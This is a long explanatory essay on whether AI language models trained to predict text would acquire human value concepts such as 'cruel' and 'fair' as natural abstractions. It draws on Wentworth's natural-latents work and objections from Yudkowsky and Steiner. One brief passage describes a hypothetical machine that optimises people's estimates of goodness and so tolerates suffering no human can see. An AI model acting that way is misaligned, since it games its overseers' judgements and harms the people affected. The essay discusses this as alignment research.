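# Human value concepts as natural joints of a world that contains humans

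## What it means for a value concept to be a joint in the world

A value concept is whatever in a mind sorts cases under an evaluative word such as "good", "fair" or "cruel", and guides the conclusions drawn about those cases. People plainly have such concepts, and since language models learned to write fluent prose, researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend) have asked whether the models have them too, and whether they match ours. Part of what they are asking is a much older philosophical question: what are value words about?

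A language model is trained on millions of sentences that contain the word "cruel". Wronged children say it in novels, lawyers argue over whether a punishment is cruel, and someone on a gardening forum complains of a cruel spring. After training, the model completes such sentences very well, so it has learned at least something about when English speakers say "cruel". It is less clear whether it has also learned something about cruelty, and it is not obvious that these are two separate things to learn.

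The model learns this through predictive training. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Nobody tells the model what cruelty is. But suppose a man in a story leaves his dog without food for a week to see what it will do. A model will predict the next page better if it assigns a high probability to the neighbours being angry, to one of them saying "cruel", and to the man making excuses. A reader's comment under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* makes the same point about pictures: a system trained to predict the English caption beneath an image will predict more accurately if it divides the image up as English speakers do.

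### Trees, latent variables and joints

A tree, to start with a concept that involves no value judgment, is a latent variable, meaning something a learner does not observe directly but that explains patterns in what it does observe. The learner observes only words about trees or the light that reaches the eye. The bias of a coin is a simpler example, because we see only the flips, but the bias explains why heads came up 700 times in 1,000. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how human values relate to people's picture of the world, extends this to nearly everything people talk about, including trees, rocks, cars and atoms, all of which we infer from raw sense data.

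An ontology is the set of objects, properties and categories that a mind or model uses to represent the world. A forester's ontology includes oaks and beeches. In principle, one could describe the same forest as a very long list of particle positions, which raises the question of why a human or machine would describe it in terms of trees.

One answer is that most details about a thing make no difference far away from it. The position of each molecule in an oak's bark, for example, doesn't affect anything that a person two fields away can see or measure. But if she knows that the tree is a living oak and how tall it is, these few facts let her predict that it will give shade in the afternoon, drop acorns in the autumn and be in the same place tomorrow. A natural abstraction is a summary of this kind, which keeps what matters for predicting distant things and which varied learners converge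 on.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that the world is full of such joints. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits the proposal into three claims: that for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains all the information about it that is relevant far away; that these summaries are the concepts people use in daily life; and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting how the gearbox behaves requires only the angle through which the gear has turned. A sled's speed could depend on anything from the wax to the phase of the moon, but in practice perhaps a dozen variables determine it. Wentworth presented the proposal as an empirical hypothesis that the tools did not yet exist to test. In a later reply to critics, headed *Results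 don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, he conceded that he had been too quick to infer from intuitions about physics that the summaries must be small.

In the old metaphor, a good division cuts nature at the joints. For value concepts, a joint is a division that many different predictors would find efficient to draw. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes this idea precise. Two learners, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but each may use a different latent variable to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent variable Λ counts as natural if it meets two conditions.

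- Mediation: given Λ, the observables are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observable alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives almost the same reading, and given the temperature, the particles in one corner carry almost no further information about those in another.

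Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain of recovering her latent variable from any mediating variable Bob might use if and only if hers is natural. Bob's variable fully accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain everything they have in common. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, and Alice can recover hers in both cases only if each observable determines it. Both results also hold when the conditions are met only approximately. Without the conditions, recovery is not guaranteed, and two learners may make identical predictions with quite different ontologies.

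The mathematics is less complete for everyday concepts than for gases. An earlier essay, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, treats dogs by comparing large random groups of them, since a single dog may be unrepresentative, for example by having three legs. The same method would apply to trees. In the essay's comments, a reader objected that no single atom of a dog carries the information that it belongs to a dog, so redundancy fails at the level of atoms. The reply was that the right condition for ordinary objects is still under study.

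A joint is a fact about the world, whereas a concept is something inside a learner. In episode 15 of the AXRP podcast (2022), Wentworth insisted on separating the structure of the world from the internal organisation of systems shaped by training or evolution. He did this so that saying such systems come to reflect the world's structure would remain a substantial claim that could turn out false.

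### Joints that exist because people do

Whether a concept is a joint depends on what else the world contains. A tree's DNA sequence predicts a great deal about distant forests in a world full of its relatives, but if that tree were the last thing left of the Earth, most of the sequence would predict nothing far away. The concept "cruel" is similar. In a universe of rock and gas, distinguishing cruel events from others would not help a predictor. Once there are people, who resent cruelty, hide it, punish it and write about it, the distinction may help, since sufficiently influential people can make a concept important for predicting distant things by using it.

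The claim that "cruel" marks a joint is weaker than the claim that cruelty would exist whatever people felt. Philosophers have mostly argued about the stronger claim. John McDowell, as Pekka Väyrynen recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, thought that not every value concept corresponds to a feature that is there "independently of anyone's value experience being as it is". He doubted that an outsider who could not enter a moral community's outlook, even in imagination, could learn to predict where the community would next apply its words.

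"Cruel" is a good test because it is what Bernard Williams called a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at once. Calling an act cruel, selfish or rude says much more about what happened than calling it bad, so these words plausibly give a text predictor more information than "good" does. Yet description alone does not seem to settle where the words apply. People would struggle to say what all the ways of being cruel have in common without relying on their understanding of "cruel". Some philosophers conclude that nothing non-evaluative unites the cases. Others, including Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, analyse thick words into description plus evaluation, but even on their analysis an outsider has to know which features people count as making a thing good or bad before she can tell where the word applies.

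If that is right, a predictor with data only on bodily movements and injuries would have trouble finding the joint. It would also need data on people's responses. A language model's data consist almost entirely of such responses, which is some reason to think it would find a division close to "cruel", though not to think it would find any particular one.

### The word, its usage, the concept and the referent

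Much confusion about what models know of ethics comes from running four things together.

The word "cruel" is a string of five letters. A spell-checker has it, and has nothing at all on when people apply it.

Usage is the pattern of when people apply a word and what they say and do afterward. For example, people apply "cruel" to tormentors more readily than to surgeons, usually want an act they call cruel to stop, and also use the word for winters and jokes. A library of every English sentence ever written would hold an extensive record of this usage but would have no concept of cruelty, because nothing in it classifies new cases.

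A reader who has the concept of cruelty can read about an unfamiliar schoolmaster who makes a stammering boy recite every morning, and judge that this is cruel, expect the boy to dread school, and think worse of the other masters for looking on. She may well have had most of the concept before she learned the word. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* makes the general argument using dogs. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into "dog" and "not dog", but people learn the word from between one and five examples, so they must already have noticed a small number of things it could name. This argument is about concepts learned by observing the world, so it may not carry over directly to a language model, which learns words and learns about the world from the same text.

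A word's referent is what the word is about, and people can get it wrong when they apply the word. In a hypothetical town, everybody calls it cruel to beat a horse and nobody calls it cruel to beat a servant. A newcomer learns the town's concept perfectly and sorts new cases as her neighbours do. If "cruel" is about something like indifference to the pain one causes, then beating servants was cruel all along, the town was mistaken, and the newcomer has learned the mistake along with the concept. This assumes that "cruel" has a referent beyond the town's habits. Non-cognitivists, who hold that people use evaluative words mainly to express attitudes such as approval and disapproval, would resist the assumption, and those who accept it disagree about what gives a word its referent.

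How people use a value word can also differ from what it refers to when an act goes unobserved. Nobody calls an act "cruel" if nobody knows of it, but if the word has a referent of the kind just supposed, the act may still be cruel. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* describes a machine that optimises for people's own estimates of how good a situation is, and therefore treats suffering as acceptable as long as no human can see it.

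The mathematics of joints is not enough by itself to choose between being cruel and being called cruel. Natural latent variables are unique only up to the information they carry, so if the two went together without exception in a model's data, they would be one variable in the theory. If they sometimes differ, they may both be joints. In the same comments on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a reader pointed out that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems superficially good but is actually bad" is too. Anyone who looks inside a model for the concept of good therefore has to check that she has not found a mixture of the two.

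### Concepts, values and motives

"Human values" can mean the concepts people evaluate with or the things people pursue. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) uses the phrase in the second sense, defining a person's values as a function V(o) that assigns a value to each outcome o the person cares about. Someone can know what a person means by "fair" without knowing that person's V. For example, two sisters may agree on what a fair division of an inheritance would be even if only one of them wants it.

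*Human Values ≠ Goodness* (Wentworth, 2025) distinguishes the two more sharply. It defines goodness as roughly the sum of the messages people spread about what others should value, such as sharing your toys, respecting your elders and not stealing. A person's values, by contrast, are what she yearns for when she imagines it. One reader objected that he counts helping sick friends among his values, though the prospect of driving over with groceries mostly annoys him, and that Wentworth's "values" are closer to what everyone else calls desires. Another described a sadist who enjoys torturing animals even though his parents and whole society taught him that it is wrong. The sadist may understand the concept of wrong perfectly well, but it isn't what motivates him.

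A model's motivation is separate from both. The value-learning paper gives the AI a representation V′ of the human's values and explicitly assumes that the AI aims to maximise V′. The assumption is needed because understanding a value concept does not entail caring about it. Joe Carlsmith, in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, agrees but thinks the two are connected in practice. He argues that training on human text plausibly gives a model concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early, and that having them early makes them more likely to shape its motivation. One can accept or reject this claim about probabilities in training regardless of what one thinks a model's concept of honesty is.

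### Two readings

What remains in dispute is what predictive training gives a model when it gives it a value concept.

On the usage reading, a model learns only how people apply value words. If it were trained on the writings of the town with the horses and the servants, it would represent what the townspeople call cruel, but however detailed that representation was, the model would not separately represent any mistakes they made about cruelty.

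On the referent reading, predictive training also leads a model to represent what the words refer to. If the same writings contain enough about what a beating does to a servant, a model trained on them would represent that beating as having the same property as the beating of the horse, even though nobody in the town had ever called it cruel.

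## The case that human concepts are joints because they cause behaviour

Both readings assume that a model picks up some value concept while it learns to predict text. The main argument for that assumption is that value judgements cause behaviour. Suppose a tenant decides that her landlord's rent increase is unfair. She sends him a stiff letter, warns a friend off the building and starts looking at other flats. Someone who knew nothing of her opinion would see three unrelated events. Her judgement explains all three, so a system that had to predict what tenants do and write would benefit from representing such judgements internally.

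The general argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People's concepts cause some of their behaviour, including what they write.
2. That behaviour and its traces make up much of the data on which a language model trains.
3. A predictor with limited capacity saves effort by representing the common causes of many observations, instead of keeping track of how each observation bears on every other.
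4. So a language model that predicts well will tend to represent people's concepts, value concepts among them.

The second premise is hard to dispute for a model that learns from novels, court reports and forum posts. The first is easier to dispute, since the tenant may simply have been short of money and found the word "unfair" afterwards. Even then, the word shapes her letter and what she says to the next landlord, and the argument requires only that concepts have some effect. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a claim about how predictors economise and does not follow from their predicting well.

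### Why good prediction is not enough

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) imagines a computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they did, including what they did because they thought something unfair, so it would contain everything there is to know about their values in the same sense that their bodies do. But finding those values in the simulation would still require working out which patterns of molecules amount to a judgement of unfairness, and accurate predictions would not be enough to identify them. Wentworth concludes that predictive power alone does not pick out human values.

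Trees raise the same difficulty. A molecule-level simulation of a forest includes every tree but has no simple part that corresponds to "tree". Some neural networks trained only to predict do have such a part. It may be a single neuron that activates when a tree is present, a channel (a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places), or a direction in the combined activity of a few neurons. Wentworth noted that this happens across a reasonable variety of network designs and datasets, so the cause can't be very specific to any one design or dataset.

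He explains that the simulation can do without a concept of trees because it carries every molecular detail forward from one moment to the next. Real systems can't hold that much information, so they have to use summaries such as "tree".

Even a limited predictor might save resources in a way that nobody could interpret. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth pointed out that a system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, with apparent noise in between. He therefore expected the extra structure to come from other features of training. Training may favour solutions that keep working when the network's internal numbers or the data change slightly, and an elaborate code would probably cope badly with either change.

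His interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentioned that networks can learn to classify images made of random pixels under random labels, but take somewhat longer than they do with real images. That would fit the idea that unnatural divisions are harder to find. But it is weak evidence for the causal argument, because it concerns structure of any kind rather than the particular structure of people's concepts.

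### What a hidden judgement is worth to a predictor

A small calculation shows what representing a cause can save. Let C be the tenant's judgement, with even odds that she finds the increase unfair. Each of her three reactions (the letter, the warning and the flat-hunting) happens with probability 0.9 if she finds the increase unfair and 0.1 if she does not. Given C, the reactions are independent. The predictor sees reactions but never C. A bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

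| What the predictor knows | Chance of predicting a reaction correctly | Uncertainty left about it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1 bit |
| One other reaction | 82% | 0.68 bits |
| Two other reactions, which agree | 89% | 0.50 bits |
| C itself | 90% | 0.47 bits |

One reaction predicts another correctly when both match C (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or neither does (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which happens 82% of the time. When two reactions agree, the probability that they match C is 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%. A predictor that has seen two matching reactions can therefore predict the third almost as well as if it had been told what the tenant thinks.

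With only three reactions, C makes the description no shorter. A table that lists the probability of every combination needs seven numbers, and a description in terms of C also needs seven, one for C and two for each reaction. With ten reactions, the table needs 1,023 numbers and the description in terms of C needs 21. So the premise about saving effort is much stronger for a judgement with many effects than for one with few. Moral judgements seem to have many effects. A person who thinks something is cruel or unfair may complain, gossip, sue, vote differently or go quiet.

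Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latent variables generalizes the argument. C meets their mediation condition exactly, because the example makes the reactions independent given C. It does poorly on their redundancy condition, which requires each reaction alone to determine C. A single reaction leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about C, nearly half the original amount.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate how much such an error weakens the guarantee that one learner can recover its latent variable from another's. If each observable leaves up to ε bits of uncertainty about the first learner's variable, then any variable that fully mediates between the observables leaves at most 2ε bits. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and takes the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails won. One batch leaves on average 0.058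 bits of uncertainty about which side won the other, so the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. For two of the tenant's reactions, the same formula gives 0.94 bits out of a possible 1, so it guarantees almost nothing.

Grouping the observations tightens the bound. Wentworth and Lorell do this with 1,000 rolls of a die, treating the first 500 as one observable and the last 500 as another. Suppose the tenant has ten reactions of the same kind, split into two groups of five. Either group leaves only 0.04 bits of uncertainty about C, and the bound falls to 0.09. If another predictor makes the same predictions about the ten reactions, and its own latent variable fully explains the connection between the two groups, then that variable must contain nearly all the information in C, though it may contain other information too.

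The theorem does not cover a predictor that has no such variable, so it supports the third premise without proving it. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition for this case. A natural latent variable is the smallest one that accounts for the connection between observables, so a system that must pass its information through a narrow channel will often tend to represent it. It is also the largest one that every observable reveals, so a system that must avoid depending on any single input will often tend to track it too. Such a predictor would not conclude from one sarcastic letter that the tenant was happy with her rent. Wentworth and Lorell add that convergence between different minds was not the main question of their paper. Other researchers have used proofs and experiments to study whether training recovers hidden causes.

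### Values as a property of people

None of this is specific to values, and values look like an unpromising case. Evolution assembled them from rules of thumb that happened to help people's ancestors reproduce, and it would be surprising if such a mixture had a tidy summary. Wentworth answers in *Alignment By Default* that a tree is the same sort of mixture, yet the concept "tree" summarises it well. He thinks the concept "human" does the same for people. Because values are not objects, he treats them as a property of people, roughly as branching patterns are a property of trees. In his view, the information in the concept "human" divides approximately into parts, one of which is values.

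On this basis he gave perhaps a 70% chance that a broad class of systems, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal stand-in for human values if trained for predictive power. He was most unsure how to think about properties of natural abstractions, the step from trees to branching. He also had considerable doubt that natural abstraction was the right approach at all. Even if it was not, he thought networks had a reasonable chance of containing a simple stand-in for values, since they contain one for many other complicated things.

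He was much less hopeful about what would follow. Even if a model had the stand-in, he gave only a 10–20% chance that further training would lead by this route to an AI that acted on it. He was also not confident that researchers would recognise the stand-in if they saw it, because nobody yet knew what type of thing to look for.

The step from trees to branching seems to be the weak one, because beeches all branch in much the same way, while people's values differ a good deal. Wentworth later partly conceded this in a comment on another researcher's summary of his estimate. He separated values from their inputs, meaning the things people care about. He put the chance that the inputs are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but was less certain about values themselves, mainly because they can differ so widely between cultures. He also recalled his original 70% estimate as being about the inputs,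 but in the 2020 essay he gave it for a simple embedding of human values, so the comment narrows the claim as well as clarifying it.

Value concepts are hard to place in this scheme. Liberty is a plausible input, since two people can share the concept and disagree about how much safety they would give up for it, and fairness seems similar. But Wentworth's examples in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* of what people care about are trees, cars and other people. None of these concepts includes an evaluation, so they are weak grounds for applying the 85% to "cruel".

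Cultural variation also affects the causal argument. If two communities mean different things by "fair", two causes are at work, and a predictor needs a stand-in for each and a way of guessing which community a writer belongs to. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth allowed that some human concepts may match no natural division. He suggested that one sign of this is that people who use such a word get confused whenever they try to talk to each other, because nobody has quite the same concept. "Cruel" does not seem badly affected. People who argue over whether a punishment is cruel mostly understand each other's claims, though the same may not be true of a word like "authentic".

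### Concepts that matter because people use them

A reader's comment under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raises a related doubt. The reader wrote that another mind can recover a human concept from the world only if the concept depends mostly on the thing it describes. That is more plausible for trees than for justice, because human ideas of justice depend partly on social instincts, which came out of a long evolutionary history that could have gone otherwise.

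The same reader then suggested, in what amounts to a reply, that agents with enough influence can make an otherwise unnatural concept natural by using it. Wentworth immediately agreed.

An arbitrary custom can still matter for predicting behaviour, as the British custom of driving on the left shows. Nobody could derive it from physics, and Britain could easily have settled on the right, but a system that predicts traffic in Leeds should represent it. Similarly, the historical accidents that shaped the concept of justice need not count against treating it as a joint, because people who have the concept run courts and write newspapers, and it affects what they do.

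Readers took the point further in the comments on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared to Yudkowsky* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will be very hard to align, had objected that human values are reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on what is inside the person who has them. One reader replied that predictions about anything closely tied to human behaviour also depend on what is inside people. People are enough like agents pursuing goals that predicting them as such takes little computation, so an efficient model of people should include their values as more or less explicit variables. The reader also expected, with less confidence, that such a model would represent what people would come to value after more reflection. The reader had found it useful, when watching a cousin grow up, to have some idea of what the cousin would care about later.

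Someone else objected that what people pursue tends to differ greatly from the values they profess. The first reader answered that a smart predictor would represent the professed values as well, "because humans use them to model themselves". A man who thinks of himself as generous may give very little away, but his idea of generosity still affects how he explains a small tip, which charity appeals he keeps, and how he reacts when his daughter calls him mean. These effects are especially important for a language model because so much of what people write is an account of themselves.

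The same reader offered an analogy with predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier if you know the right answer. Likewise, people often try, and mostly fail, to explain what they would value if they were more coherent and had thought harder. A model could predict their words better if it clearly represented what they were failing to describe. If this is right, predictive training somewhat favours models that represent more than the pattern of people's judgements, as the referent reading requires.

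The analogy assumes, however, that people are trying to describe something definite. The objector doubted this, arguing that neither what people want nor what they would endorse on reflection is coherent enough. A maths problem has an answer that doesn't depend on the students, but philosophers dispute whether a question about cruelty has an answer that is independent of people in this way. Without the assumption, the causal argument supports only representing whatever causes the behaviour. The tenant wrote her letter because she judged the increase unfair, and she would have written the same letter if she had been wrong.

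A year and a half later, Wentworth returned to one of Yudkowsky's examples in the thread, the concept "easy to understand". He tentatively suggested that "easy for a human to understand" is arguably a natural concept even for a nonhuman mind, insofar as that mind is modelling humans. But he did not expect an AI to use the concept internally as a human does. A person uses it to decide whether to reread a page, for example, while an AI might use it only to predict whether someone else will. Similarly, a model could have the concept "unfair" as part of its model of people without ever using it to evaluate anything. The reader who defended explicit value variables made a similar concession, that there was little reason to expect the AI's own values to be related to those variables in a way people would like.

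### Precedents in philosophy

Daniel Dennett defended something close to the premise about saving effort in *Real Patterns* (1991), a paper about beliefs and desires. He held that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is more efficient than a list of every element. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. Computing every cell predicts the grid perfectly, but someone who notices that certain cells form a "glider", a shape that moves diagonally across the grid, can predict much of what will happen with a tiny fraction of the work, at the risk of an occasional mistake.

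Dennett thought that attributing beliefs and desires to people works the same way, and that the gain in prediction is good reason to call the beliefs and desires real. He also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same noisy data and both predict well. His criterion therefore supports the claim that value concepts can be real joints, but does not show that they are the only ones.

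Tsou (2025) picks out two ideas from Ian Hacking's work on how concepts and people act on each other. One is "making up people", in which a classification such as "autism" gives people a new way to understand themselves. The other is the looping effect, the causal process through which classifications and the people they classify change each other. *Issues in the Rhetoric of Science* contrasts such people with quarks, which do not interact with the word "quark". A patient diagnosed with multiple personality disorder can learn what the diagnosis means, and she often comes to behave as people with the disorder do, which appears to confirm the diagnosis. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2006) described groups that change in this way as moving targets.

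Looping is good evidence that concepts cause behaviour, but it complicates the conclusion that they are joints, because a predictor may find it hard to rely on a concept that keeps changing what it describes. Ron Mallon, in *The Construction of Human Kinds* (2016), argued that shared categories often stabilise human kinds. When everyone in a community uses a category and knows that everyone else does too, the people it covers face lasting expectations and incentives, and they tend to keep behaving in ways that fit it. Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, also stresses that feedback can stabilise a human kind, and argues that philosophers were wrong to treat instability as the source of the problem. Tsou doubts that looping is a good way to distinguish the classifications of the human sciences from those of the natural sciences.

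Hacking's examples are kinds of people, whereas value words more often classify acts. But people hear the words others use for their acts, and may respond. A farmer whose customers begin to call his cages cruel may build bigger cages or take the photographs of them off his website. Either way, the customers' concept has changed what a predictor will observe.

### How long such a joint lasts

Under the causal argument, a concept is a joint only while people who have it influence what the model has to predict. A system that predicts tides doesn't need the concept of fairness. A system that predicts the letters of eighteenth-century gentlemen needs the concept of an insult that only a duel can answer, but one that predicts this year's tenancy disputes doesn't. A language model trains on both, so the concept of such an insult may remain a joint in its data long after people have stopped acting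 on it.

The concepts a learner forms also depend on what it has to get right. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth remarked that an alien who observed the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of trees, just like an alien who had never seen the planet. Predictive training on text leaves less room for such indifference, because the model is penalised for every word it fails to predict, including the words in the tenant's letter.

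Concepts also change while people are using them. Another reader in those comments described how American law traditionally gave a landowner control of everything above his land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, the law changed so that landowners could not forbid flights. Wentworth replied that people had only fixed a bad definition, and the natural concept behind it had stayed the same. He may be right about the concept, but pilots and judges act on the definition, so anyone who wanted to predict their behaviour had to learn the new one.

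A joint of this kind can also weaken gradually. Suppose software wrote most of the tenant's letters and chose most of her flats, so that each of her reactions matched her judgement only 60% of the time. One reaction would then predict another 52% of the time, and knowing C would reduce the uncertainty about a reaction from 1 bit to 0.97 bits. At 50%, her reactions would be unrelated to her judgement. She might still think the increase unfair, but representing this would not help predict her behaviour.

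## The case that a good predictor may divide the world differently

The causal argument is a reason to expect a predictor to represent whatever makes the tenant write her letter, but it doesn't settle whether the predictor would divide up her motives as she does, with a category for "unfair". Most doubters still expect a powerful model to predict people very well, but they think it could do so with different categories.

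### Reflective concepts

In 2022, Yudkowsky described the thinking of AI systems as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Two years later, in a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared to Yudkowsky*, he distinguished between kinds of concepts. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, since that concept serves purely to predict the natural world. He expected less agreement on concepts about what one can do with things, and least on reflective concepts such as human values, whose boundaries depend on what is inside the thinker.

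Whether a page is "easy to understand", for example, depends on how much effort it takes to read, and effort is a feature of human minds. An AI with nothing like effort might sort pages by which of seven kinds of method works on them, or only by whether it can predict them at all. A reply in the thread gave "appealing" as another example of a reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of concepts that are not reflective. Another participant argued that human values are reflective because much of what people value is a state of themselves, such as being happy or out of pain, and because people want some control over their own futures.

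The objection has some force for "cruel". A woman who wonders whether a joke is cruel can imagine being the target of it and judge largely from her own reactions, without needing a description of them. A system without such reactions would have to represent them explicitly, so a division that is easy for her could be hard for the system, which might then use a different one.

But one thinker's internals are part of another thinker's environment. A participant in the thread pointed out that one can rewrite any of the reflective examples as facts about the speaker, so that "appealing" becomes "appealing to people like her". The participant also expected to be able to learn what an extraterrestrial species values, and what it finds easy to understand, without using any of the mental machinery people use to reflect on themselves.

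*Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game on a six-by-six board whose squares are each black or white. System A scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. System B scores a point for every white square on the outer rim and every black square in the inner four-by-four block. If both have to keep their programs short, A will probably end up with the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and B with "rim" and "middle". The essay concludes that shared abstractions come mainly from similarities between the systems, including their goals, and not from the world.

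A commenter then put both systems on the same board, so that A has to predict which squares B will flip. If A assumed that B's preferred colours were the same as its own, it would be right about 18 of the 36 squares, but using the categories "rim" and "middle" it would be right about all of them. So A has a reason to learn B's categories, even though they don't help A choose its own target colours. A language model is in roughly this position, because people wrote most of its data.

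The reply does not show that the categories are easy to learn. "Rim" takes a line of code, and "what people like her would find cruel" takes much more. But it is also doubtful that reflective concepts form a separate class. As someone objected in the thread, a Catholic priest may hold that a couple whose marriage was annulled were never married, while their neighbours say that they were. The answer depends on how much weight the person judging gives to church and state, so even "marriage", one of the supposedly non-reflective examples, depends partly on the thinker. If a predictor can learn "marriage" from text, then "cruel" isn't unlearnable merely because it depends on the thinker. Wentworth gave a probability of perhaps 10–20% that Yudkowsky is basically right about how alien AI systems' ontologies will be.

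### Predicting people better than people do

A different objection is based on the error in human predictions. One critic of Wentworth's hypothesis argues that a system with much lower error than the human ontology allows would need a different ontology, and that every ontology capable of such accuracy may be very unlike ours. The critic still expects powerful AIs to understand people perfectly well, as an adult understands a four-year-old who divides the world into Good people and Evil people. The adult can follow the child's reasoning and predict that the child will want to replace the Evil people in the government with Good ones, but she doesn't use those categories when she thinks about the government herself.

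In *The AI is the model*, Charlie Steiner uses "native ontology" for the world model that an AI uses to make its best predictions. If Steiner wants to go to the gym, nothing in a native ontology of atoms corresponds to what he wants. To find that want, the AI needs an abstract model of Steiner as someone who has wants, and abstractions for "go" and "gym" that fit that model. The same problem would arise for value concepts in any system that predicted people by simulating them in much finer terms.

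Wentworth again answers that such a simulation takes too much computation. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, he added that a system can also save computation by using an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, but that its predictions will then be wrong. He claims that a system has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly with little computation.

This seems right about molecules, and no language model simulates its authors atom by atom. It is less convincing about descriptions that fall between molecules and everyday concepts. Suppose tenants who find their rent increases unfair are of two equally common kinds, angry and worn down. Angry tenants write the letter 98% of the time and worn-down tenants 82% of the time, which averages to the 90% in the earlier example. Distinguishing the two kinds reduces a predictor's uncertainty about whether such a tenant writes from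 0.47 bits to 0.41. The gain is small, so a predictor with little capacity would do better to ignore the distinction, but one with capacity to spare would draw it. Limited computation therefore favours summaries, but not always the ones people use, because people have their own limits.

In this case we could still recover "unfair" by combining the two finer categories. A predictor whose categories cut across ours would be a bigger problem. It might group the worn-down tenants with contented ones who have found jobs elsewhere, because both will be gone by spring, and then no combination of its categories would match "finds it unfair". Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latent variables is of limited help here, because it concerns two learners who assign the same probabilities to what they observe, and a system that predicts people much better than people do assigns different ones.

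A value concept could split when a model's ontology changes. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses how to extend a concept sensibly when the picture of the world behind it changes, using "mass" as an example. Newton's physics has one quantity called mass. In special relativity, a body's resistance to acceleration grows with its speed but its rest mass does not, so the old concept has two successors that agree at everyday speeds. "Cruel" could split in the same way. Suppose a model came to represent pain as two properties, a bodily avoidance reaction and felt distress, which always occur together in people and dogs but not in lobsters. "Cruel" would then have two possible successors, and what people have said about the treatment of people and dogs would not determine which one applies to boiling a lobster.

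A predictor can also keep a concept only to model the people who believe in it. Chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from burning things, but predicting what Joseph Priestley would write about a candle still requires the concept. Similarly, a model could stop using "cruel" to explain events but still use it to predict what people say about them.

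That would be enough for the usage reading but not for the referent reading, because a model can represent phlogiston as something Priestley believed in without representing anything that "phlogiston" refers to.

### Too many concepts of human values

Steiner argued in December 2022 that even if human values are a natural abstraction, this might not help much. In *Take 4*, he considers the hope that people and an AI will share nearly the same abstraction of human values, so that engineers need only find the AI's version and make it the target. This hope fails if human values are not natural, and it also runs into trouble if there are too many natural abstractions. People talk about one another in many ways, for different purposes, and call more than one of the resulting abstractions "human values". If any of these are natural, he thinks it just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and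 they might even form a continuum.

A person's "values" could mean what they spend money on, what they would say at a job interview, or what they would want for their children. Each helps predict something about them. A researcher who found one of these inside a model would have found a real joint, but it might not be the one she was looking for.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a published reply self-labelled "Unconfident", holds that an abstraction is more natural the more strongly efficient learning algorithms favour it and the simpler its form in most efficient representations of the world. The most natural abstractions would also be the ones that AI systems use. The reply defines "ideal values" as the subset of human values that we would be happy for powerful systems to pursue if we were fully informed. It offers a guess that the most natural abstraction in the area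 is the "minimal latents" of ideal values, a minimal model of what the various versions of human values have in common, rather than ideal values themselves.

In the comments, one reader objected that this seems to grant Steiner's point, because a model would learn something other than the values we want. Another asked what the minimal model could be used for. The reply, given without an argument, was that it would be safe to optimise for, in the sense of not endangering humanity's survival.

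A case with numbers makes the difficulty easier to see. Ann, Bea and Carl have earned £1,200 together, and three notions of fairness apply.

| Notion of fair | Ann | Bea | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | £400 | £400 | £400 |
| By hours worked | £600 | £400 | £200 |
| By need | £200 | £400 | £600 |

Under all three notions, Bea should get £400 and nobody should go without. A minimal model of what the notions share would contain this much but very little about how to divide the other £800 between Ann and Carl, which is what Ann and Carl would be arguing about. The definition also requires someone to pick out the ideal values before finding their minimal latents, and picking them out was the original task. Ranking abstractions by naturalness would single one out, but the reply doesn't show that this is the one people want.

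Wentworth has a better answer to part of the objection. He holds that the natural abstractions agents use in an environment form a discrete set, not a continuum. If so, people can use examples to pick out the notion they mean. Three well-chosen cases labeled "fair" or "unfair" could pick one notion out of eight, and twenty could pick one out of a million, provided that each case rules out half of the remaining notions. With a continuum, the labels would narrow the range but never reduce it to one notion. Steiner would partly agree, since he concludes only that the structure of the world determines most of the choice of notion instead of almost all of it, and that people must choose their examples with more care.

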